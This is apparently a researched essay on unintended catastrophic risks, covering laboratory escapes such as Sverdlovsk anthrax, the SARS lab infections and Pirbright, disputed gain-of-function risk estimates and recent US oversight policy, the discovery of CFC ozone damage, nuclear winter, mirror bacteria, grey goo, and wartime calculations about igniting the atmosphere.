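| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | 1 | Very limited | The laboratory is the accepted source, but the route is in dispute |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 | People near the plant, and animals up to 60 km away | Conclusive |
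| SARS, Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003–2004 | 1 | None from Singapore or Taipei; a short chain from Beijing | Conclusive, though some routes are unknown |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, 2007 | No people; officials had 1,578 animals killed | Eight premises | Conclusive for the site, but not for which of its two facilities |

The Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had a large accidental release of anthrax after someone at a military plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent. Nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, and most had lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. The known death toll is 66, but the true number may be higher because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. A larger leak would have killed more people downwind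 but could not have started a pandemic, because anthrax hardly ever passes between people.

The return of H1N1 influenza in 1977 may have begun with a mistake. This type of flu had disappeared in 1957. In May 1977 it appeared in north-eastern China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It was usually mild and mostly affected people under about 25, who had grown up without being exposed to it. Flu viruses mutate constantly, yet this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer in the intervening years.

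How the virus left the freezer is less certain. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* names a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial as the most likely origin. Dhawan and colleagues suspect an insufficiently weakened vaccine strain, partly because many samples had a trait typical of experimental live vaccines. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an escape, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still treats the theories as unconfirmed. An escape from a vaccine trial would also count as an accident, since the researchers would have meant to protect people, not to restart an extinct disease.

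Some experts had foreseen this kind of danger. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 where experts urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain, because the vaccine viruses might spread. A near miss occurred in 2005, when test kits containing H2N2, another flu virus that no longer circulates, were sent by mistake to laboratories in 18 countries. Nobody born since 1968 had encountered H2N2. American and international health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

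### How people contained the others

The laboratory SARS infections came soon after the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore, a student caught SARS while working on West Nile virus because the samples were contaminated with the SARS virus. In Taipei, a military scientist caught it while hurrying to clean up a leaking waste bag in a BSL-4 laboratory before flying to a conference. Neither infected anyone else.

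At the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, four people caught SARS separately in early 2004. One of them, a graduate student who did not work with the virus, took a train home while ill. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people, and the outbreak ended after 11 cases.

Only one of the six laboratory infections spread further, partly because people with SARS nearly always had symptoms, so officials could find and isolate most patients. That would be much harder with a virus that often spreads without causing symptoms. The first official report on the Beijing outbreak left out two infections from February, although both infected students had been in hospital. If the institute had acted on those infections, it might have prevented the later ones.

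Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, is the last person known to have died of smallpox. According to UnHerd (2020), the virus reached her through a service duct, but OpenMind's *the murky history of lab leaks* describes how this explanation became less clear after the head of the laboratory died and the university was cleared of blame. Investigators who don't know the route can't be sure which safeguard failed.

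At Pirbright in southern England, the foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a waste pipe that people on the site knew was damaged. Floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated, and Pirbright was the only British site with permission to keep the virus. Officials missed an infected farm and lifted restrictions on moving livestock too early, and a second group of cases appeared in September. They could still end the outbreak by killing every animal at risk, which isn't an option in a human outbreak.

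### What the record leaves out

Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths. Leaks that infect nobody seldom get into the literature, so we can't infer from these figures that four out of five leaks reach the public.

American records give a better idea of how often exposures lead to infection. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one infection in five started an outbreak, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that eleven infections would start none. Many of the pathogens in these reports also spread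 poorly between people.

Some much larger outbreaks are less well known. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests. Researchers later became less sure of a laboratory origin, because almost the same virus reappeared in 2000 far from any laboratory that worked with it. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. More than 10,000 people tested positive, though officials reported no deaths.

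A case in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish even the basic facts. A 28-year-old woman who worked at a plague research institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died of pneumonia. K. R. Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears* reported that Russian officials put more than 200 of her contacts in quarantine but said there was no risk of an epidemic. By mid-October they had ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named another cause, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says WHO had asked for details five times. Outsiders have no way to check whether she caught anything at work.

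### The origin of COVID-19

Official inquiries have not settled where COVID-19 came from. Dhawan and colleagues report that WHO missions in 2020 and 2021 considered a laboratory origin highly improbable. A WHO advisory group later favoured an animal origin but could not exclude a laboratory accident, because it had not received all the information it asked for.

The evidence that COVID-19 came from a laboratory is incomplete, as is the evidence that it came from animals at a market. The first known cluster of cases was in Wuhan, which has two major coronavirus research centres, and several early patients had no link to the Huanan market, where traders sold wild animals. But nobody has shown that either centre had the virus before the outbreak. Investigators found traces of the virus at the market, including on stalls linked to wildlife, but could not tell whether infected animals or infected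 people had brought it in. Nobody has identified an animal that passed the virus to humans.

Dhawan and colleagues also listed warning signs from their seven outbreaks, such as an unusual strain or a slow government response. COVID-19 shows several of these signs, though the researchers stress that this does not establish its origin. They are right to be cautious, because a sign is evidence for a leak only if it is more common in leaks than in natural outbreaks, and they drew their list from leaks alone.

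### The dispute over risky influenza research

The H5N1 experiments of 2011 set off a public dispute about the risk of an escape. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 60 per cent of people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories made versions that spread more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which changes in wild viruses health officials should watch for. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work in early 2012, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

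Other virologists then proposed similar work on H7N9, another bird flu. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, objected that no international rules governed whether such research should go ahead. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, proposed applying the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for research on human subjects. They read the code as allowing researchers to put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method would produce them.

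Applying that test requires an estimate of the risk. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of the main attempts to produce one. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby started from infections in BSL-3 laboratories and put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year (one laboratory doing such work for one year). They estimated that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

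Multiplying the higher probability by each death toll gives the expected number of deaths per laboratory-year:

0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000

0.001 × 1,400,000,000 = 1,400,000

These are the two ends of the published range. Combining the lower probability with the lower death toll would give an expected toll of 200. An expected toll of 2,000 a year is an average that comes from a very small chance of an enormous disaster, and in almost every year nobody dies.

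The virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 projects, used the same data but accounted for the special precautions in his laboratory. He concluded that his work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which covers all such research in the United States.

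| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Chance of an accidental pandemic per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One BSL-3 laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Infection data from a US research institute, cited by Rozell | One laboratory worker | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the United States | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | His own research | About 0.000000003% |

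### Where the gap comes from

Fouchier's estimate of the probability that a pandemic would start is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The gap comes from how much he thought his precautions reduced the risk. The death toll doesn't contribute to it, because his estimate doesn't include deaths.

Multiplying the effects of several precautions can easily produce such a large calculated reduction. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it ten-million-fold, but only if they fail independently. If a single cause, such as an unnoticed mix-up of samples, defeats all seven one time in 10,000, they can cut the risk by no more than about 10,000-fold. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year would then fall to about 1 in 10 million a year at best, which is still small but more than 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

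The SARS infections suggest that such shared causes exist. The student in Singapore did not know that SARS was in the samples, and the student in Beijing was not working with SARS. Precautions designed for people who knowingly handle a virus would have done little to protect either of them. Also, no one could check a figure of thirty-three billion years against experience, so it is no more reliable than the assumptions behind it.

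Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. An average BSL-3 laboratory may be less careful than one under international scrutiny, and infections with other pathogens are an uncertain guide to how an altered flu virus would spread. Their highest death toll is about what would result if a third of the world's population caught a flu that killed 60 per cent of those infected. But the 60 per cent figure is based on known H5N1 cases, which probably exclude many mild ones, and a version that spread easily between people might be less deadly.

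Even the accident data are inconsistent. The second row of the table gives a higher risk for one worker than the first gives for a whole laboratory, although most laboratories employ several people. Gryphon's range for the entire country is no higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for one laboratory. These estimates vary widely, but Fouchier's figure is still far outside their range.

The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. Fourteen laboratories were working on versions of bird flu that spread through the air between mammals in 2017. If each had a risk in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be between 1.4 and 13 per cent. With Fouchier's figure, the chance would be practically zero. A government deciding whether to fund this work would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it believed.

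### Could an escape end humanity?

A death toll of 1.4 billion would pass Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, but more than four-fifths of the world's people would survive. Several things make it unlikely that a pandemic would kill nearly everyone. A disease spreads more slowly as infected people meet fewer people who can still catch it. In the standard model of an epidemic, if each patient infects two others at first, about a fifth of the population never catches the disease, even if nobody tries to stop it. This protection would be weaker if survivors of a very deadly disease crowded together. Isolation can also protect people, as it did in 1918, when American Samoa kept out the influenza pandemic by quarantining ships. After a laboratory escape, doctors also have an advantage if staff admit the accident quickly and can tell them exactly which pathogen is spreading.

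Most laboratories also work with natural pathogens, which humanity has already survived. Plague caused two of the deadliest pandemics in history, and doctors can now cure it with antibiotics if they treat it early. An engineered pathogen could be worse if it evaded vaccines and drugs, or spread widely before causing symptoms. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, are an extreme example of a threat humanity has never faced.

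Estimates of existential risk are higher for engineered pandemics than for natural ones. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey of experts at a 2008 conference in Oxford. They gave a natural pandemic a 5 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people by 2100 and a 0.05 per cent chance of causing extinction. For an engineered pandemic, the figures were 10 and 2 per cent. If these estimates are right, about one in 100 natural pandemics that kill more than a billion people would cause extinction, compared with one in five engineered pandemics on that scale. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 0.01 per cent for natural pandemics and 3 per cent for engineered ones. The figures for engineered pandemics include deliberate attacks, so little can be inferred from them about accidents alone.

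Another approach is to multiply the chance of a pandemic by the chance that it would be existential. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's estimate to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. If one in 10,000 such pandemics ended humanity, the yearly risk of extinction would be between about 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million. If one in 100 did, the risk would be 100 times as high. No past pandemic shows which proportion is closer to the truth. A laboratory escape could cause an existential catastrophe, but the record supports only the claim that escapes can cause pandemics.

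### Oversight since 2025

The US government has moved from reviewing the riskiest experiments to refusing to fund them. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist vaccines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued notices in May and June 2025 to carry out the order (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

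*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets out the permanent rules. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks such a change, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review projects that might fall into this category before an agency can fund them. If a permitted project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the lead scientist must stop it and notify the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review process.

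Reactions to the new US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research were divided. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research needed to detect and treat disease. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), some scientists who favour tighter rules feared that vague wording would cause confusion. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, welcomed the policy, including its provision for borderline cases that no list could anticipate.

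The ban targets the experiments that matter most for existential risk, those that could produce a pathogen worse than any found in nature. It would have done little to prevent the escapes in Birmingham, Beijing or Pirbright, where the pathogens were natural and the failures involved everyday handling and maintenance. A separate NIH proposal is more relevant to these escapes. NIH's current biosafety guidelines cover work with genetically engineered material, although other federal rules already apply to some dangerous natural pathogens. The draft, open for comment until 19 October 2026, would extend the guidelines to natural agents that cause human disease and require institutions to report every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including possible exposures (NIH, 2026). These reports could help laboratories learn from one another and narrow the wide range of risk estimates.

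Neither measure covers everyone. Congress would have to pass a law to stop privately funded work, as the July policy acknowledges and Jones Day (2026) repeated in November. The policy also encourages other countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, but the only penalty it allows is withholding American money. If three-quarters of the research takes place abroad, as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumed, ending all of it in the United States would remove only about a quarter of the risk, plus the risk from any work that American funding supports elsewhere.

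## How are dangers nobody intended found before they strike?

Virologists already know that gain-of-function research is dangerous, so governments can write rules for it. Other dangers have built up for decades before anyone suspected them. Police can uncover a planned attack by watching the plotters, who have to recruit helpers and buy materials. Nobody plans an unintended danger, so someone has to find it by inquiry, for instance by working out where a chemical goes after it leaves a spray can.

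### CFCs and the ozone layer

Around 1930 a team led by the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safer replacement for the poisonous or flammable gases used in early refrigerators. CFCs do not burn, and they react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected them over the Atlantic, far from any factory, but he and his colleagues saw no conceivable hazard in them.

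The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what would eventually happen to the gas. In *Nature* in 1974, they argued that CFCs would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects life on the ground from most of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

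The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss caused by them, but production for other uses continued. The US National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to about 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984, which made the problem look less urgent.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. The survey had been measuring ozone there from the ground since the 1950s. An American satellite had recorded low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

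Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause, but they had not predicted a hole over Antarctica. Their theory left out the icy clouds of the polar winter, which turn chlorine into more reactive forms. Without the measurements, governments would have kept preparing for a small, gradual loss. The theory gave researchers an obvious cause to investigate once the hole was found. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs, and later agreed to end it. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

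About 44 years passed between the invention of CFCs and the first warning, and another 11 before anyone saw the ozone hole. Luck was part of the reason the delay did not do more damage. In his Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought its use would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

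### Nuclear winter

Monitoring could not have revealed nuclear winter in time, because observing it would have required a nuclear war. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight after such a war. In 1983 Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published simulations in *Science* of the effect on the climate. In their main case, with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the interior of continents fell to between −15 and −25 °C. By then nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years, and military planners had studied blast and fallout closely but had paid little attention to smoke.

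The simulation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry heat from the oceans to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included those winds and found much milder cooling, which some people called a "nuclear autumn". They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions very unlikely, though the cooling could still ruin harvests.

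Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) contrasts two teams' predictions. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that less soot would form and spread, making the consequences less severe.

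The disagreement is mainly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within weeks. That amount is roughly

area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

If one team's figure for each of the four factors is twice the other's, its final figure is 16 times as high. Real fires have not settled the matter. In 1991 Carl Sagan and others feared that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells would rise high enough to disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but it stayed low and the effects were regional. In 2017, however, smoke from Canadian forest fires rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres as sunlight warmed it, much as the nuclear winter models had assumed, though these fires, like those in Kuwait, did not burn a city.

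The discovery's effect is also hard to judge. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had influenced him, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the world's arsenals fell from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. But the end of the Cold War would probably have brought large cuts anyway. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

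### Mirror bacteria

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before any existed. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, but laboratories have made some of the parts, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

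Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because living things recognise one another's molecules by shape. The immune system often has to bind to a microbe's molecules or cut them up before it can respond, and mirror molecules may not fit its receptors and enzymes. For the same reason, the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. It could then multiply in soil, people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that it would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* points out that a lack of predators might make up for scarce food, and that scientists could engineer the bacterium to digest more nutrients.

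Some of the scientists who raised the alarm about mirror bacteria had wanted to build them. The synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass recount in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working on a mirror cell around 2018. The US National Science Foundation held a meeting on mirror bacteria in 2019, and by 2024 many of the researchers involved had changed their minds, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Adamala said there was no single moment when they realised the danger. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and Glass want work towards mirror life to stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

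Scientists who give up their own projects to warn of a danger are unusually credible, because they lose work by doing so. David Relman, one of the 38, said in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that the group had also looked for a fatal flaw in its reasoning, hoping to find one, and could not. Their case is still weaker than a demonstration, because it rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on general principles of biology. A direct test would require making the organism they are warning against.

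Others consider the alarm premature. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some scientists think mirror life is more than ten years away and would require a lot of money. A broad ban could also stop useful work, because mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and might make longer-lasting drugs. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, the risk rises sharply once a mirror organism can copy itself, while the risks of mirror molecules alone are low. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would be a difficult case in between, because it would help chemists make such drugs but also remove an obstacle to building a mirror cell. Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines at a debate in Geneva (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

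The warning has probably stopped most of the work directly aimed at mirror bacteria. According to The Biologist, the scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make them. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 treats the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. But the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that no government had yet banned the work by law.

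Voluntary restraint may not last once mirror life becomes easy to create. Think Global Health warns that if the technology became feasible, it would be hard to stop a determined person from using it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and commitments from funders, then regulating the key technologies. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises starting on laws and treaties alongside these voluntary measures, because they take so long. It also advises against relying heavily on countermeasures. If ordinary immune defences would fail against a mirror bacterium, most of the protection has to come from preventing its creation.

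### How discovery changes a risk

In the classification by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a discovery can change a risk's class even if nobody changes their behaviour, as happened with burning coal.

| Danger | When it began | First warning | Class before the warning | Class if people carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | Latent risk | Commons risk |
| Nuclear winter | With the large arsenals of the Cold War | 1982–1983 | Unforeseen effect of a conflict or accident risk | Foreseen effect of the same risk |
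| Mirror bacteria | Early work around 2018; no organism exists | 2024 | Unseen risk | Accident risk |

The remedy also changes once a danger is known. Before 1974, the way to reduce the risk from CFCs was to study them. Afterwards, the main difficulty was that any company that gave them up alone would lose sales to its rivals, while everyone shared the benefit. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by binding the rivals too. Similarly, a laboratory setting out to build a mirror bacterium in 2018 mainly needed to consult an immunologist, but today it would need containment and outside review.

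People who continue after a credible warning also bear more responsibility. Midgley could not reasonably have known what CFCs would do, but a manufacturer in 1988 could. The years in between are harder to judge. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, and in 1988 it announced that it would phase them out. Its excuse for waiting weakened gradually, as scientists had a plausible mechanism for ozone damage by 1974 and had found a hole in the ozone layer by 1985. Warnings also reach people at different times, so a technician who has never heard of the danger may still be acting innocently when the head of the laboratory is not.

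Fear of blame leads people to hide mistakes, and it can also discourage them from looking for dangers. A company may prefer not to investigate if knowing about a danger would make it liable. Requiring companies to investigate, and penalizing those that don't, would reduce this incentive to stay ignorant.

### Why a longer list need not mean a more dangerous world

A list of existential risks compiled in 1984 could have included CFCs and nuclear winter, which a 1973 list would have left out. Both dangers already existed in 1973, so the world was less safe then than it looked. Discovering that CFCs threatened the ozone layer made it possible to reduce the threat.

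Asteroids are a clearer example because astronomers can count them. In 2002 Bostrom cited an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have since tracked 95 per cent of such asteroids, including hundreds that were previously unknown. None of the newly found asteroids was on course to hit the Earth, so the estimated risk fell by a factor of 24, to the 1 in 120,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for the coming century.

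Some additions to the list reflect real increases in danger. Nobody could have engineered a virus in 1900, for example. To tell whether the world has become more dangerous, we need to know when each danger began as well as when someone noticed it.

### When a warning informs an attacker

Publishing a danger that scientists discovered by accident can help someone turn it into a weapon. The mousepox experiment was a warning to other researchers, but it also showed how to make a poxvirus deadlier. The H5N1 experiments could help health officials monitor wild birds only if the virologists revealed which mutations to look for. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of the experiments. It reversed its advice a few months later, and the journals published the work in full.

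Whether to publish a warning depends on how many people need it and how much it would help an attacker. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 laboratories are unknowingly doing work that gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. If a public warning persuades 18 to stop, the combined annual risk falls from about 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Publishing would make everyone safer as long as it raised the annual chance of a successful attack by less than about 1.8 percentage points. If only one laboratory is doing the work, a private letter could remove the danger without telling anyone else.

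The case for publishing a warning about mirror bacteria was fairly strong. Several groups were working toward making them, funders and regulators had to understand why that work should stop, and an attacker could not use the information for at least a decade. The case would weaken if the parts became cheap. As is often possible, the warning could also explain the danger without explaining how to make the bacteria.

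The July 2026 policy takes a similar approach. It suggests that journals review manuscripts on potentially dangerous research more strictly than usual, and tells institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. But it generally does not prohibit purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents. A harmful design could therefore exist as a computer file before any biosafety rule applied to it.

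### Grey goo and false alarms

Some warnings turn out to be exaggerated. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each made one copy every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days unless they ran out of raw materials first. He warned that escaped machines might reduce all life to "gray goo", and this image became far better known than the rest of his book.

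Drexler later retreated from it. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing on that scale did not require self-copying machines. A factory could hold its tools in fixed positions and supply them with prepared chemicals, much as an ordinary factory does, and the tools would not work outside it. A machine that could survive in the wild and copy itself would be much harder to design and of no use to a manufacturer. Drexler told *Nature* he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He and Phoenix still worried that someone might build such machines deliberately, a concern Bostrom had raised in 2002.

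Drexler therefore retreated only on the accident, not on the physics. He had mainly misjudged engineering practice, by assuming that useful machines would also be able to escape. Mirror bacteria are different because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves and live almost everywhere, and a mirror version would only need to share those abilities.

We should expect many false alarms even from careful reviewers, because most technologies cannot destroy the world. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new technologies are gravely dangerous, and that reviewers recognise 80 per cent of these but also wrongly condemn 10 per cent of the safe ones. They will raise 16 justified alarms and 98 mistaken ones, so only about one alarm in seven will be right. This is a good reason to respond to a first warning with further research instead of an immediate ban, unless the next experiment could itself cause the disaster.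 Warnings still deserve attention, because the reviewers have found 16 of the 20 real dangers.

### Searching for what nobody has noticed

Horizon scanning is meant to make such discoveries depend less on chance. A group of experts regularly looks for developments that could become important, often by proposing candidates, scoring them privately, discussing them and scoring them again. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists from different regions and disciplines. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular scans for unseen and latent risks, but stress that the results must reach people who can act on them.

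A scan is limited by what its participants know. Everyone at the 2019 meeting foresaw mirror bacteria, but many still saw an opportunity. For the later warning, immunologists and ecologists worked with people who knew how to build cells. A scan that includes only a technology's developers will probably miss this kind of danger, because the harm often occurs in a system that someone else studies.

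Some dangers will remain unnoticed however good the search. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in his 2002 list of ways humanity might end, because he thought it foolish to assume that people had already imagined every serious risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next century. That is the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics, more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war, and about a fifth of his 1 in 6 estimate for total existential risk.

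The main argument for including an allowance for unforeseen risks is that leaving it out is the same as setting it at zero, and history gives us good reason to think zero is too low. Someone who estimated humanity's prospects in 1930 would have omitted nuclear war, engineered viruses and hostile AI, which now account for most of the danger in lists like Ord's. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed may well pose the greatest direct risk of human extinction.

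Ord's specific figure of 1 in 30 is much harder to justify. Suppose that a new technology with the power to end humanity appears every 20 years, or five in the next century. His figure would be about right if each carried a risk of 0.7 per cent. If each were only as dangerous as he thinks nuclear war is, at 0.1 per cent, the total risk would be about 1 in 200. Nobody knows how many such technologies will appear or how dangerous each will be, and the history of grey goo suggests that some will look worse at first than they are.

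An estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has described is almost impossible to refute. Critics can test an estimate for nuclear war by asking how often alarms occur or how much soot would rise, but they have nothing similar to check for an unknown danger. Ord says his estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh replies that it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them. An estimate for unknown dangers is most useful as a reason to spend money on protection that works whatever the cause, such as food reserves and shelters. It is much less useful for ranking risks, because a new guess could change the ranking even if nobody had learned anything about the world.

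## How can the chance of an accident that has never happened be estimated?

Some accidents have never happened but, unlike Ord's unforeseen risks, can be described, so scientists can try to estimate their probability. For an accident with no precedent, such as an experiment that destroys the planet, they have no record of false alarms or laboratory infections to start from. They have to rely on theory and evidence from similar events in nature.

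### Two calculations from the same weapons programme

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nuclei in it fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the American bomb project.

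Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up a calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would add to the hot air with the energy the air's electrons would radiate away. A reaction could sustain itself only if the gain exceeded the loss. Where they lacked data, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* notes that the margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce.

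The three physicists gave no probability and recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how anyone could have derived such a number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

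Later work supports Bethe. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that a bomb could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the oceans only if it had a force of 20 million megatons and seawater contained about 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as it does.

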